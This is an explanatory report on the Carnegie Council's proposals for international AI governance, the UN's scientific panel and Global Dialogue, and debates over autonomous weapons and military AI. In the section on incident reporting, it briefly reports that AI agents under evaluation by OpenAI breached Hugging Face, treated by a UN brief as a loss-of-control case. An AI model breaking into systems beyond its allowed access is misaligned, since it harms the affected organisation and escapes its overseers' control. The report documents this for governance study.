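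The framework mentions the passport without explaining it, but Kaspersen explained it three months later in the Carnegie Council's *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023). Expert reviewers would add a "stamp" whenever a system took in new data, connected to other systems, acquired a new purpose or went out of service. A health ministry that could not afford its own tests could then read the triage model's passport and see the model's history in other countries.

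Suppose a hospital now discovers that the model underrates chest pain in women. The hospital files an incident report, and regulators in the other four countries use the free audit tools to look for the same fault. The company retrains the model and needs a new stamp.

The drafters do not explain whether the normative body could withdraw the passport or fine the company if it refuses, or could only publicise the refusal. They also do not explain what would make the company register the model in the first place. Health ministries could refuse to buy unregistered models, one of the indirect means of enforcement that Wallach and Marchant had collected in 2018, but a company with a popular product could sell to less careful buyers.

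### The observatory as a climate panel for AI

A day after the framework came out, the Council published a fuller plan for the observatory by Geoff Mulgan of University College London, Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four colleagues. Kaspersen and Wallach later included the plan in their submission to the United Nations. It modeled the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988 to give governments scientific information for their climate policies.

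Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed six activities for the observatory. It would keep a standardised global database of incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems, chosen by how many people they affected, how many hours people spent with them and how much was at stake. It would gather scattered data on spending, locations and uses, and convene working groups on subjects such as jobs, education and health care. It would offer governments model laws and publish an annual report.

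The two designs overlap, but the framework's observatory is mainly a record of individual systems, while Mulgan and Malone's would also study AI's effects on society. For instance, their working group on labour markets would forecast how language models would affect jobs. This made their version better suited to the initiative's original subject, since a registry of products would show little about who gains or loses income.

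The observatory proposal acknowledged that the IPCC works too slowly for AI. It called for quick assessments, contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and incentives for whistleblowers. Like the IPCC, the observatory would choose its contributors from people nominated by its member organisations and leave decisions to governments.

The comparison with climate science is weak because scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, while much of the information an AI observatory would need belongs to companies. Working faster would not fix this. Mulgan and Malone complained that companies often keep such information secret on purpose. They wrote that the observatory would "ideally" set rules for access to models, but did not explain why companies would obey them.

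### Soft law first, a treaty later

On 29 September 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach sent both plans to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, together with Kaspersen's essay and the abstract of a paper on soft law. In the paper, *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen explained how most of the framework could begin without a treaty. They thought only the normative body needed one. The observatory would benefit from a treaty, or at least a UN resolution, but could start without either.

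Wallach, Anka Reuel and Kaspersen preferred hard law but turned to soft law because they expected a treaty to take too long. Soft law can also prepare states for a treaty by letting them try out commitments before formalising them. Their example was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it.

The paper divides the work of governing AI into ten functions, from international dialogue to public trust. Existing bodies already did some of it. UNESCO and the OECD had issued principles, for example, and IEEE and the standards body ISO were turning principles into technical standards. Wallach and colleagues found several gaps:

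- No comprehensive international register recorded AI incidents, including those that never became public.
- No central institution studied both the risks and the opportunities of AI, so governments depended heavily on research by the companies that sold it.
- Companies had little commercial reason to build some tools that the public needed, such as software for detecting disinformation made with AI.
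- Most certification programmes kept their criteria private, so outsiders could not examine them.
- People from poorer regions and marginalised groups seldom took part in international decisions.

They did not think existing forums could fill these gaps. In their judgment, the leading AI companies controlled the Partnership on AI, and the interests of the G7 countries controlled the Global Partnership on AI.

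The observatory partly repeated earlier ideas. Wallach and colleagues listed the governance coordinating committee and the network planned for ICGAI among its predecessors. Unlike the coordinating committee, the observatory would collect its own data, including incident reports and system records. That would make it more useful, but also more expensive and more dependent on companies' cooperation.

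Kaspersen's essay proposed 17 steps to connect existing efforts until states could agree on binding rules, ideally in a treaty. She called the steps "middleware", after the software that lets different programs work together. Besides the passport and an incident database, she proposed independent expert teams to look for faults in AI systems, an assembly where states could agree to restrict dangerous uses, and a portal, borrowed from arms control, where states and companies would declare what they were developing.

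Some of the steps conflict. Kaspersen wanted global technology firms to meet every quarter in a "Technology Alignment Council", which she thought would help prevent too much power from concentrating in a few hands. A permanent forum for the largest firms could easily give them more power, and the framework had warned against letting companies capture their regulators. She also declined to rank the steps, which leaves a government with little money unsure where to begin.

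### Objections to the plan

Some of the doubts about global control of AI appear in the proposals themselves. Kaspersen conceded that centralised governance can stifle innovation and that some competition between regulators is useful. Mulgan and Malone expected countries to want incompatible rules. China had recently proposed to ban language models that produced content subverting state power, while the United States would probably want as much freedom as possible.

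They replied that countries can share facts without sharing policies. Two governments can read the same incident report and respond differently. Kaspersen added that without any coordination, companies can move to the countries with the weakest rules. The first reply is a good defence of the observatory but not of the normative body, which can promote global standards only if countries agree on some.

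A different criticism is that AI governance is more likely to develop through many overlapping institutions than to follow one design. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) emphasised in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that managing AI's risks would require coordination among many actors with different interests, values and perceptions. The initiative had largely accepted this. Kaspersen wrote that different organisations could perform different functions, and Wallach and colleagues took no position on whether a new body should sit inside the UN. But a divided system still needs a coordinator, as Wallach had argued since his work on the GCC.

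The hardest questions concern neutrality, money and enforcement. The drafters called their framework a skeleton that "begs countless questions", including how to keep the institutions neutral and who would settle political and technical disagreements. In the Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), Wallach and Kaspersen repeated this and accepted that the normative body might take longer to establish than the observatory. They wanted the framework to stimulate further thought, which is a fair aim for a concept note. But they did not discuss funding, even though they wanted the technical tools to be free and Wallach had in 2015 identified money as a central problem for the GCC.

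### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, which do part of this work. Its members decided to create both when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly set out the rules for both in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution of 26 August 2025.

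The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research, publish an annual report and issue shorter briefs when they see a need. They must not prescribe policies, and they cover only non-military AI. The Secretary-General recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026), and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest.

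The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. On 1 July, it released its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments but found them fragmented and rarely tested for whether they work. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The framework's registry of testing histories was meant for countries without that expertise, though the drafters had mainly poorer ones in mind.

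The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and civil society compare approaches and discuss cooperation, but it cannot make binding rules. Its first product was a summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

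- AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects.
- Countries remain divided by their computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone.

These four points are broad enough for almost any government to accept, and none of them is a prohibition. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups had asked for the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design, among other things.

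The table compares the functions that the initiative wanted with what existed in late 2026.

| Function in the 2023 framework | Closest counterpart in late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Review of laws and standards | The panel's inventory of governance instruments | The panel does not keep track of which ones countries accept most widely |
| Annual report | The panel's annual report | It excludes military AI and cannot prescribe policies |
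| Global debate | The Global Dialogue | It meets for at most two days a year |
| Registry of incidents | The OECD's AI Incident Monitor | The OECD does not represent all countries |
| Registries of applications, testing histories and origins | None in either UN body's mandate | Countries without their own experts have no common record to consult |
| Normative body with limited enforcement powers | None in either UN body's mandate | The Dialogue can discuss rules but cannot enforce them |
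| Independent certification | None in either UN body's mandate | The panel describes institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic" |
| Free technical tools | None in either UN body's mandate | The Dialogue can discuss open-source software but does not have to provide any |

The UN has thus built the parts of the proposal that require the least from companies. A panel can summarise published research, and diplomats can meet, without any developer sharing its records. The registries, certification and enforcement would all require companies to disclose information or change their products. Even the easier parts took time; the framework called for an observatory immediately, but the panel's first report came out three years later.

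Much remains to be done on incident reporting. In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The response was fast for a scientific body, but it assessed one well-known case after the fact. An incident register would also collect the smaller failures that nobody outside a hospital or company hears about.

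Governments have shown some interest in such reporting. The European Commission has drafted a template for reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that advanced economies discussed sharing information about incidents at another meeting in 2026. Anyone building a global register would first have to decide on its design. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven dimensions of such a system, including its policy goal and who submits the reports. The 2023 framework left most of these choices open.

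### Neutrality, money and credit

The panel has also had to answer the questions about neutrality and funding that the framework left open. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. This arrangement is transparent, but the panel depends partly on a few donors continuing to give. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

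The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, which protects the panel's members from political pressure, but governments may ignore findings they had no part in. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argued that scientific bodies decline unless they balance credibility among scientists with legitimacy among governments.

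Scientists can also be accused of taking sides when they try not to. The panel's report defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this definition leaves out the people who develop and train them, and that policies based on the report may overlook who is accountable. He acknowledged that the report elsewhere traces harm to decisions about design and deployment. This weakens his charge that it erases responsibility, but he is right that a definition can have political effects, because other institutions copy it. An observatory like the one the initiative wanted would face the same problem each time it decided what to count as an incident.

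The UN's panel resembles the observatory, but neither the panel's founding resolution nor its first report credits the initiative as an influence. None of the report's 386 references names the Carnegie Council, Wendell Wallach, Kaspersen or Mulgan.

The similarities have other possible explanations. The IPCC was an obvious model for anyone designing a scientific panel. The panel members' warning that policymakers need evidence but may receive it too late to act is close to the Collingridge dilemma, which was already decades old. The Secretary-General had also proposed a high-level panel on AI before the framework appeared, as its drafters noted.

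Wallach and colleagues report that they presented the framework in July 2023 to a council of UN agencies working on AI and at the ITU's AI for Good summit. Amandeep Singh Gill, who was the technology envoy when Kaspersen and Wallach made their submission, now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Their ideas could plausibly have influenced the panel, perhaps through the UN advisory body that reported in 2024, but the panel's founding documents do not establish this.

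## Military AI, the closure in 2024 and the Council's AI work since

The initiative could study military AI, which is outside the mandate of the UN's scientific panel. Kaspersen had worked on disarmament before the initiative began, and Wallach had long supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

### Wallach's case for a ban

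In a September 2016 Carnegie Council interview, *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence*, Wallach accepted that autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, but thought that a government expecting few losses would start wars more readily. He also feared "flash wars", similar to the sudden stock market crashes when trading programs react to one another. Two countries' weapons might kill a thousand people before anyone understood what had set them off.

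His broader concern was that autonomous weapons would weaken the principle that some person or organisation has to answer for the harm a machine causes. He therefore wanted a person present when the crucial decision was made, and did not think it enough for an officer to have given the machine its orders hours or weeks earlier.

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach (2017) explained why a ban would be hard to write and enforce. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. The difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code, which a government could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

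States could not agree on a definition either. The British delegation at the UN insisted that a weapon was autonomous only if it had nearly human abilities. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted any machine that could perform a task without immediate human intervention. Wallach gave the example of a walking robot carrying explosives to a military outpost that becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. A strict rule would require somebody to check the site before the explosives go off. But commanders can do little to redirect many cruise missiles after launch, and states would not accept a definition that covered those missiles.

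Wallach proposed starting from the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans. States could agree on that first and argue about borderline weapons later. He would exempt defences against incoming missiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, and expected other exceptions, probably including robots that protect refugees. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to ensure that the weapon was controllable and that somebody was accountable for it.

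The exceptions make the plan more practical, but they fit badly with his reasons for it. He called the offensive use of autonomous weapons *mala in se*, or evil in itself, because machines lack empathy and judgment and cannot be held responsible, but a machine that guards refugees also lacks empathy and judgment.

His argument from unpredictability avoids this problem. Complex systems sometimes behave unexpectedly. Each software update can require retesting, and nobody can adequately retest a system that keeps learning on the battlefield. Wallach measured risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequences, so a fault an army might tolerate in a machine gun would be unacceptable in a nuclear missile. He thought nearly all states could agree to prohibit autonomous weapons that launch nuclear warheads, and that campaigners could build a broader ban from there. The argument is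 strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for small weapons, whose risks he expected military planners to accept.

Wallach also expected states to violate the ban more often than they violate the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He still thought the ban was worth having because it would justify punishing offenders and slow an arms race.

### The case against a ban

The initiative does not appear to have taken a common position on a ban. Wallach argued for one under his own name, and Kaspersen interviewed people who thought a ban would not work. Outside the initiative, the Council also hosted supporters of a ban, including Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who called for one in *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020).

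Heather Roff of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, made the main case against a ban in a June 2024 interview for the Carnegie Council. She asked what exactly a ban would prohibit. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets, she argued, the Allies already had one in 1944 to defend against German V-1 flying bombs. Radar tracked the bomb, a computer calculated where to fire, and a fuse set off the shell when it came close enough to the bomb. People only turned on the equipment and loaded the shells. A ban on such systems would outlaw missile defence, and cruise missiles rely on much of the same technology.

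Wallach's exemption covers missile defence, but Roff also described a weapon that attacks only tanks within a set area. People choose the kind of target and the area, and the weapon picks which tank to attack. Wallach's rule would forbid this because nobody approves the attack on a particular crew.

Roff understood human control differently. With Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, she had developed the concept of "meaningful human control", which nearly all states at the UN talks came to use. It required testing weapons before a war, limiting their use during it, and having a way to hold people accountable afterwards. She said it had never required a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision to attack. Wallach insisted that it should require one. States can therefore endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether the tank weapon is acceptable.

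A month later, Kaspersen interviewed Paul Scharre, a former soldier at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *AI & Warfare* (Carnegie Council, 2024), Scharre said that armies could clearly comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and surrendering soldiers, when using autonomous weapons. He was less sure that all armies would. But he thought AI was too widely available to keep from them, and that a rule against all autonomy was "probably not very practical". He wanted regulations that states could actually achieve.

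Opponents of a ban also point out that machines may improve. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that banning weapons on the basis of current technology's limits made little sense. That is a good reply to Wallach's claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but it does not answer his claim that a machine cannot be responsible for a death.

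Scharre still wanted to leave some decisions to people. With good data, a program could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than a soldier can. But whether the person holding the rifle is a lawful target depends on what that person has been doing and what is happening nearby, and reasonable people may disagree. He also warned that armies abandon limits under pressure. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused much soul-searching after the First World War, but the United States declared it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This history is equally reason to doubt that a ban would hold in a major war and that armies would restrain themselves voluntarily.

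Although the episode's title mentions deterrence, Scharre spoke mostly about arms control. He denied that there was an AI arms race, because the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 percent of US military spending. He saw two useful lessons in the history of nuclear weapons:

- **Control the key ingredient.** Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling plutonium and uranium. The most advanced AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a single Taiwanese company made with technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Governments could restrict these chips without affecting most everyday uses of AI.
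- **Share safety technology with rivals.** The United States developed permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Scharre said that it gave the technology to its competitors, because it did not want a rogue Soviet commander to use a bomb either. He hoped that governments could find similar safety measures for military AI.

The first lesson would do little about autonomous weapons, since many of them don't need advanced chips. Scharre acknowledged that his greatest concern was the safety of the most capable AI models, where he thought the risks could be much larger.

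The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford said states had been talking for a decade. The Secretary-General was preparing a report that many hoped would lead to a treaty, but the United States, Russia and India said existing humanitarian law was enough. The talks had produced no treaty when the initiative closed.

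### Targeting with a human in the loop

Rosen's interviewer was Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Council and a member of the initiative's board. He had founded a centre for studying drones at Bard College in New York State and been a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute. The Carnegie Council's *Arthur Holland Michel* lists work from 2020 to 2024 on the technical and societal limits of AI ethics, surveillance, and the use of drones and face recognition in Ukraine. In a Red Cross report in May 2024, Holland Michel warned that AI could introduce "unaccountable errors" into warfare, as the Carnegie Council's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024) notes.

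Rosen told him that the argument over autonomous weapons distracted people from AI that armies were already using with humans in the loop. Israel had said it used AI to find targets faster in Gaza. It attacked about 25,000 targets in the first two months of the war, more than four times as many as in its previous wars there. A former head of the Israeli military had said the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day during the 2021 conflict.

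These figures are evidence of faster targeting, but they don't show how many civilian deaths AI caused. Rosen acknowledged this and complained that Israel had disclosed very little about its systems. She asked whether officers examined the machine's suggestions carefully or merely approved them, since people tend to trust a computer's output. This is a serious problem for Wallach's position, because an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button has given the real-time approval Wallach wanted while exercising little judgment.

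Rosen thought that AI could reduce civilian harm if armies used the time it saved to review targets more carefully, but she doubted that they would. In the American drone programme, precise weapons had still killed civilians when the intelligence was wrong, and making force easier to use had led to more of it.

### Money from technology companies and obedience to machines

In his main essay on military AI for the initiative, *The Techno-Military-Industrial-Academic Complex* (2022), Wallach objected to a $15.3 million gift to Yale, his own university, from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google. The gift paid for a programme on AI, emerging technologies and "national power". As a graduate student, Wallach had taken part in the 1969 strike at Harvard over the university's complicity in the Vietnam War. He now feared that technology companies would join the military and the universities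 in a similar alliance.

He accused Schmidt of encouraging a new cold war with China through a book and a national commission on AI, while seeking defence contracts for companies in which he had an interest. A Yale official assured Wallach that the programme would include critical views. Wallach replied that institutions often co-opt their critics, and noted that Yale had not named the programme after international cooperation or security.

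The conflict of interest deserved attention, but the essay offers no evidence that the gift changed anyone's research. Wallach had also benefited from a technology fortune. As he said in the 2016 interview, the Future of Life Institute, which funded his workshops, had received $10 million from Elon Musk for work on safe AI. A rich donor can evidently fund a critic of the industry, though Wallach could reasonably answer that Schmidt's programme had a more partisan purpose.

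The initiative's 2023 essay *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* is about generative AI, which produces text and images, and mentions war only in comparisons. It uses two ideas from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Her "banality of evil" referred to Adolf Eichmann, an apparently ordinary official who helped carry out the Holocaust by obeying orders without question. "Radical evil" means treating people as superfluous.

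According to the essay, AI encourages the first by stating falsehoods confidently to people who have stopped questioning it, and the second by making human effort redundant. It explicitly denies that AI developers are comparable to Eichmann. It calls for independent review of safeguards before companies deploy generative AI, and a ban on tools that enable totalitarianism.

The warning about obedience is persuasive, and it applies directly to an officer who approves a computer's list of targets. The comparison with radical evil is much weaker. An employer who automates a job may treat the worker badly, but does not thereby deny that the worker's life has value. The essay partly concedes this when it says that eliminating jobs is "arguably evil" if society gives people no other way to live well.

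### Two ideas borrowed from arms control

Kaspersen took a more practical approach in her October 2023 paper on "middleware", which the Carnegie Council published. Two of the paper's proposals came from arms control.

The first was a declaration portal, where Kaspersen wanted both states and companies to declare which AI systems they were developing, how they were developing them and where they were deploying them. Under some arms control agreements, governments declare their weapons and facilities so that other governments can compare the declarations with what they already know and ask questions. Kaspersen described the portal as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes rivals less likely to misjudge one another. Scharre also favoured such measures, which can work when states are not ready for a treaty.

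Her second proposal was an assembly modelled on the conferences where a treaty's members review it and agree on further steps. It could meet even without a treaty. States would use it to prohibit or restrict uses of AI that threatened international stability. Autonomous weapons would be an obvious candidate, though Kaspersen did not single them out.

Both proposals would be easier to start than a treaty but would lack its force. Declarations about software would be hard to check, for the reasons Wallach had given in 2017. States would have the strongest motive to hide their most important military systems, and Kaspersen accepted that national security would affect what they disclosed. An assembly's decisions would be political promises unless states later made them binding. Kaspersen asked whether the International Court of Justice could settle disputes or whether states would need a new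 court, but did not answer the question.

### The closure

The initiative was still active in the summer of 2024. On 3 June the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024) introduced Wallach as the initiative's co-director. In July the podcast released its last three listed interviews, with Scharre, Hooker and Elisabet Haugsbø, president of the Norwegian technology union Tekna.

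The Carnegie Council now lists Holland Michel and both directors as former fellows. Its page on the initiative gives no reason for the closure and no exact date within 2024.

Little is on record about what the directors have done since. The Carnegie Council's profile *Wendell Wallach* lists him as a scholar at the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics and a senior adviser to the Hastings Center, among other posts, but names no new project. A new edition of *A Dangerous Master* was out by June 2024. Kaspersen's listed affiliation is IEEE, with which she was already involved while she ran the podcast.

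### The Council's AI work since 2024

The Council had begun other work on AI before the initiative ended, much of it about war. In April 2024 it and an Oxford institute held a panel on AI in armed conflict (Carnegie Council, *Algorithms of War*, 2024). The two organisations held another that September at an international summit on military AI in Seoul (Carnegie Council, *Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The speakers included Rosen and Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whom Kaspersen had interviewed about AI and warfare for the Council (Carnegie Council, 2021). Rosen then set out her conclusions from the summit for the Council in *From Principles to Action*.

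The Carnegie Council's later events turned to diplomacy and competition between states. In November 2025, *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* covered how the race to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, might affect international relations. In April 2026, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, New York State's chief AI officer, led *The Ethics of AI Agents in Global Governance*, on the use of AI agents by diplomats and international organisations.

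The Council also supports younger professionals through its Carnegie Ethics Fellows, three of whom wrote about AI and the integrity of elections in 2024. The Council's *Framing ethical perspectives* describes another programme, the Carnegie Ethics Accelerator, as an incubator for ethics in technology and public policy.

In the Council's journal, *Ethics & International Affairs*, Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame made a legal and moral case for banning autonomous weapons. She drew on natural law, a tradition that combines legal and moral teaching, and counted the Vatican among the ban's supporters.

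In September 2026 the journal published *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay by Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London. Schwarz (2026) argued that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on whether weapons comply with the law, although a lawful act can still be unethical. She described responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects and see them as human beings rather than data points. She wanted people to ask whether what they do now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

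Schwarz's question is broader than Scharre's concern with lawful use. Every strike in a campaign might pass a legal review while faster targeting makes the whole campaign more destructive, as Rosen feared in Gaza. But her question is harder to turn into a rule, because officials would have to predict a weapon's long-term effects before buying it.

Schwarz has also appeared on the Council's *Values & Interests* podcast to discuss the growing role of venture capital and Silicon Valley companies in the defence industry. The Council has therefore continued to cover Wallach's worry about concentrated power since the initiative closed.

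Inequality is no longer the organising subject of the Council's AI work. Some of that work still touches on it, such as a podcast with Jimena Viveros titled "Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency: Building an Inclusive AI Future". But the technology events the Council featured in 2025 and 2026 dealt with geopolitics, space and AI agents. None was about wages, retraining or workers' rights, the subjects the initiative's podcast began with.
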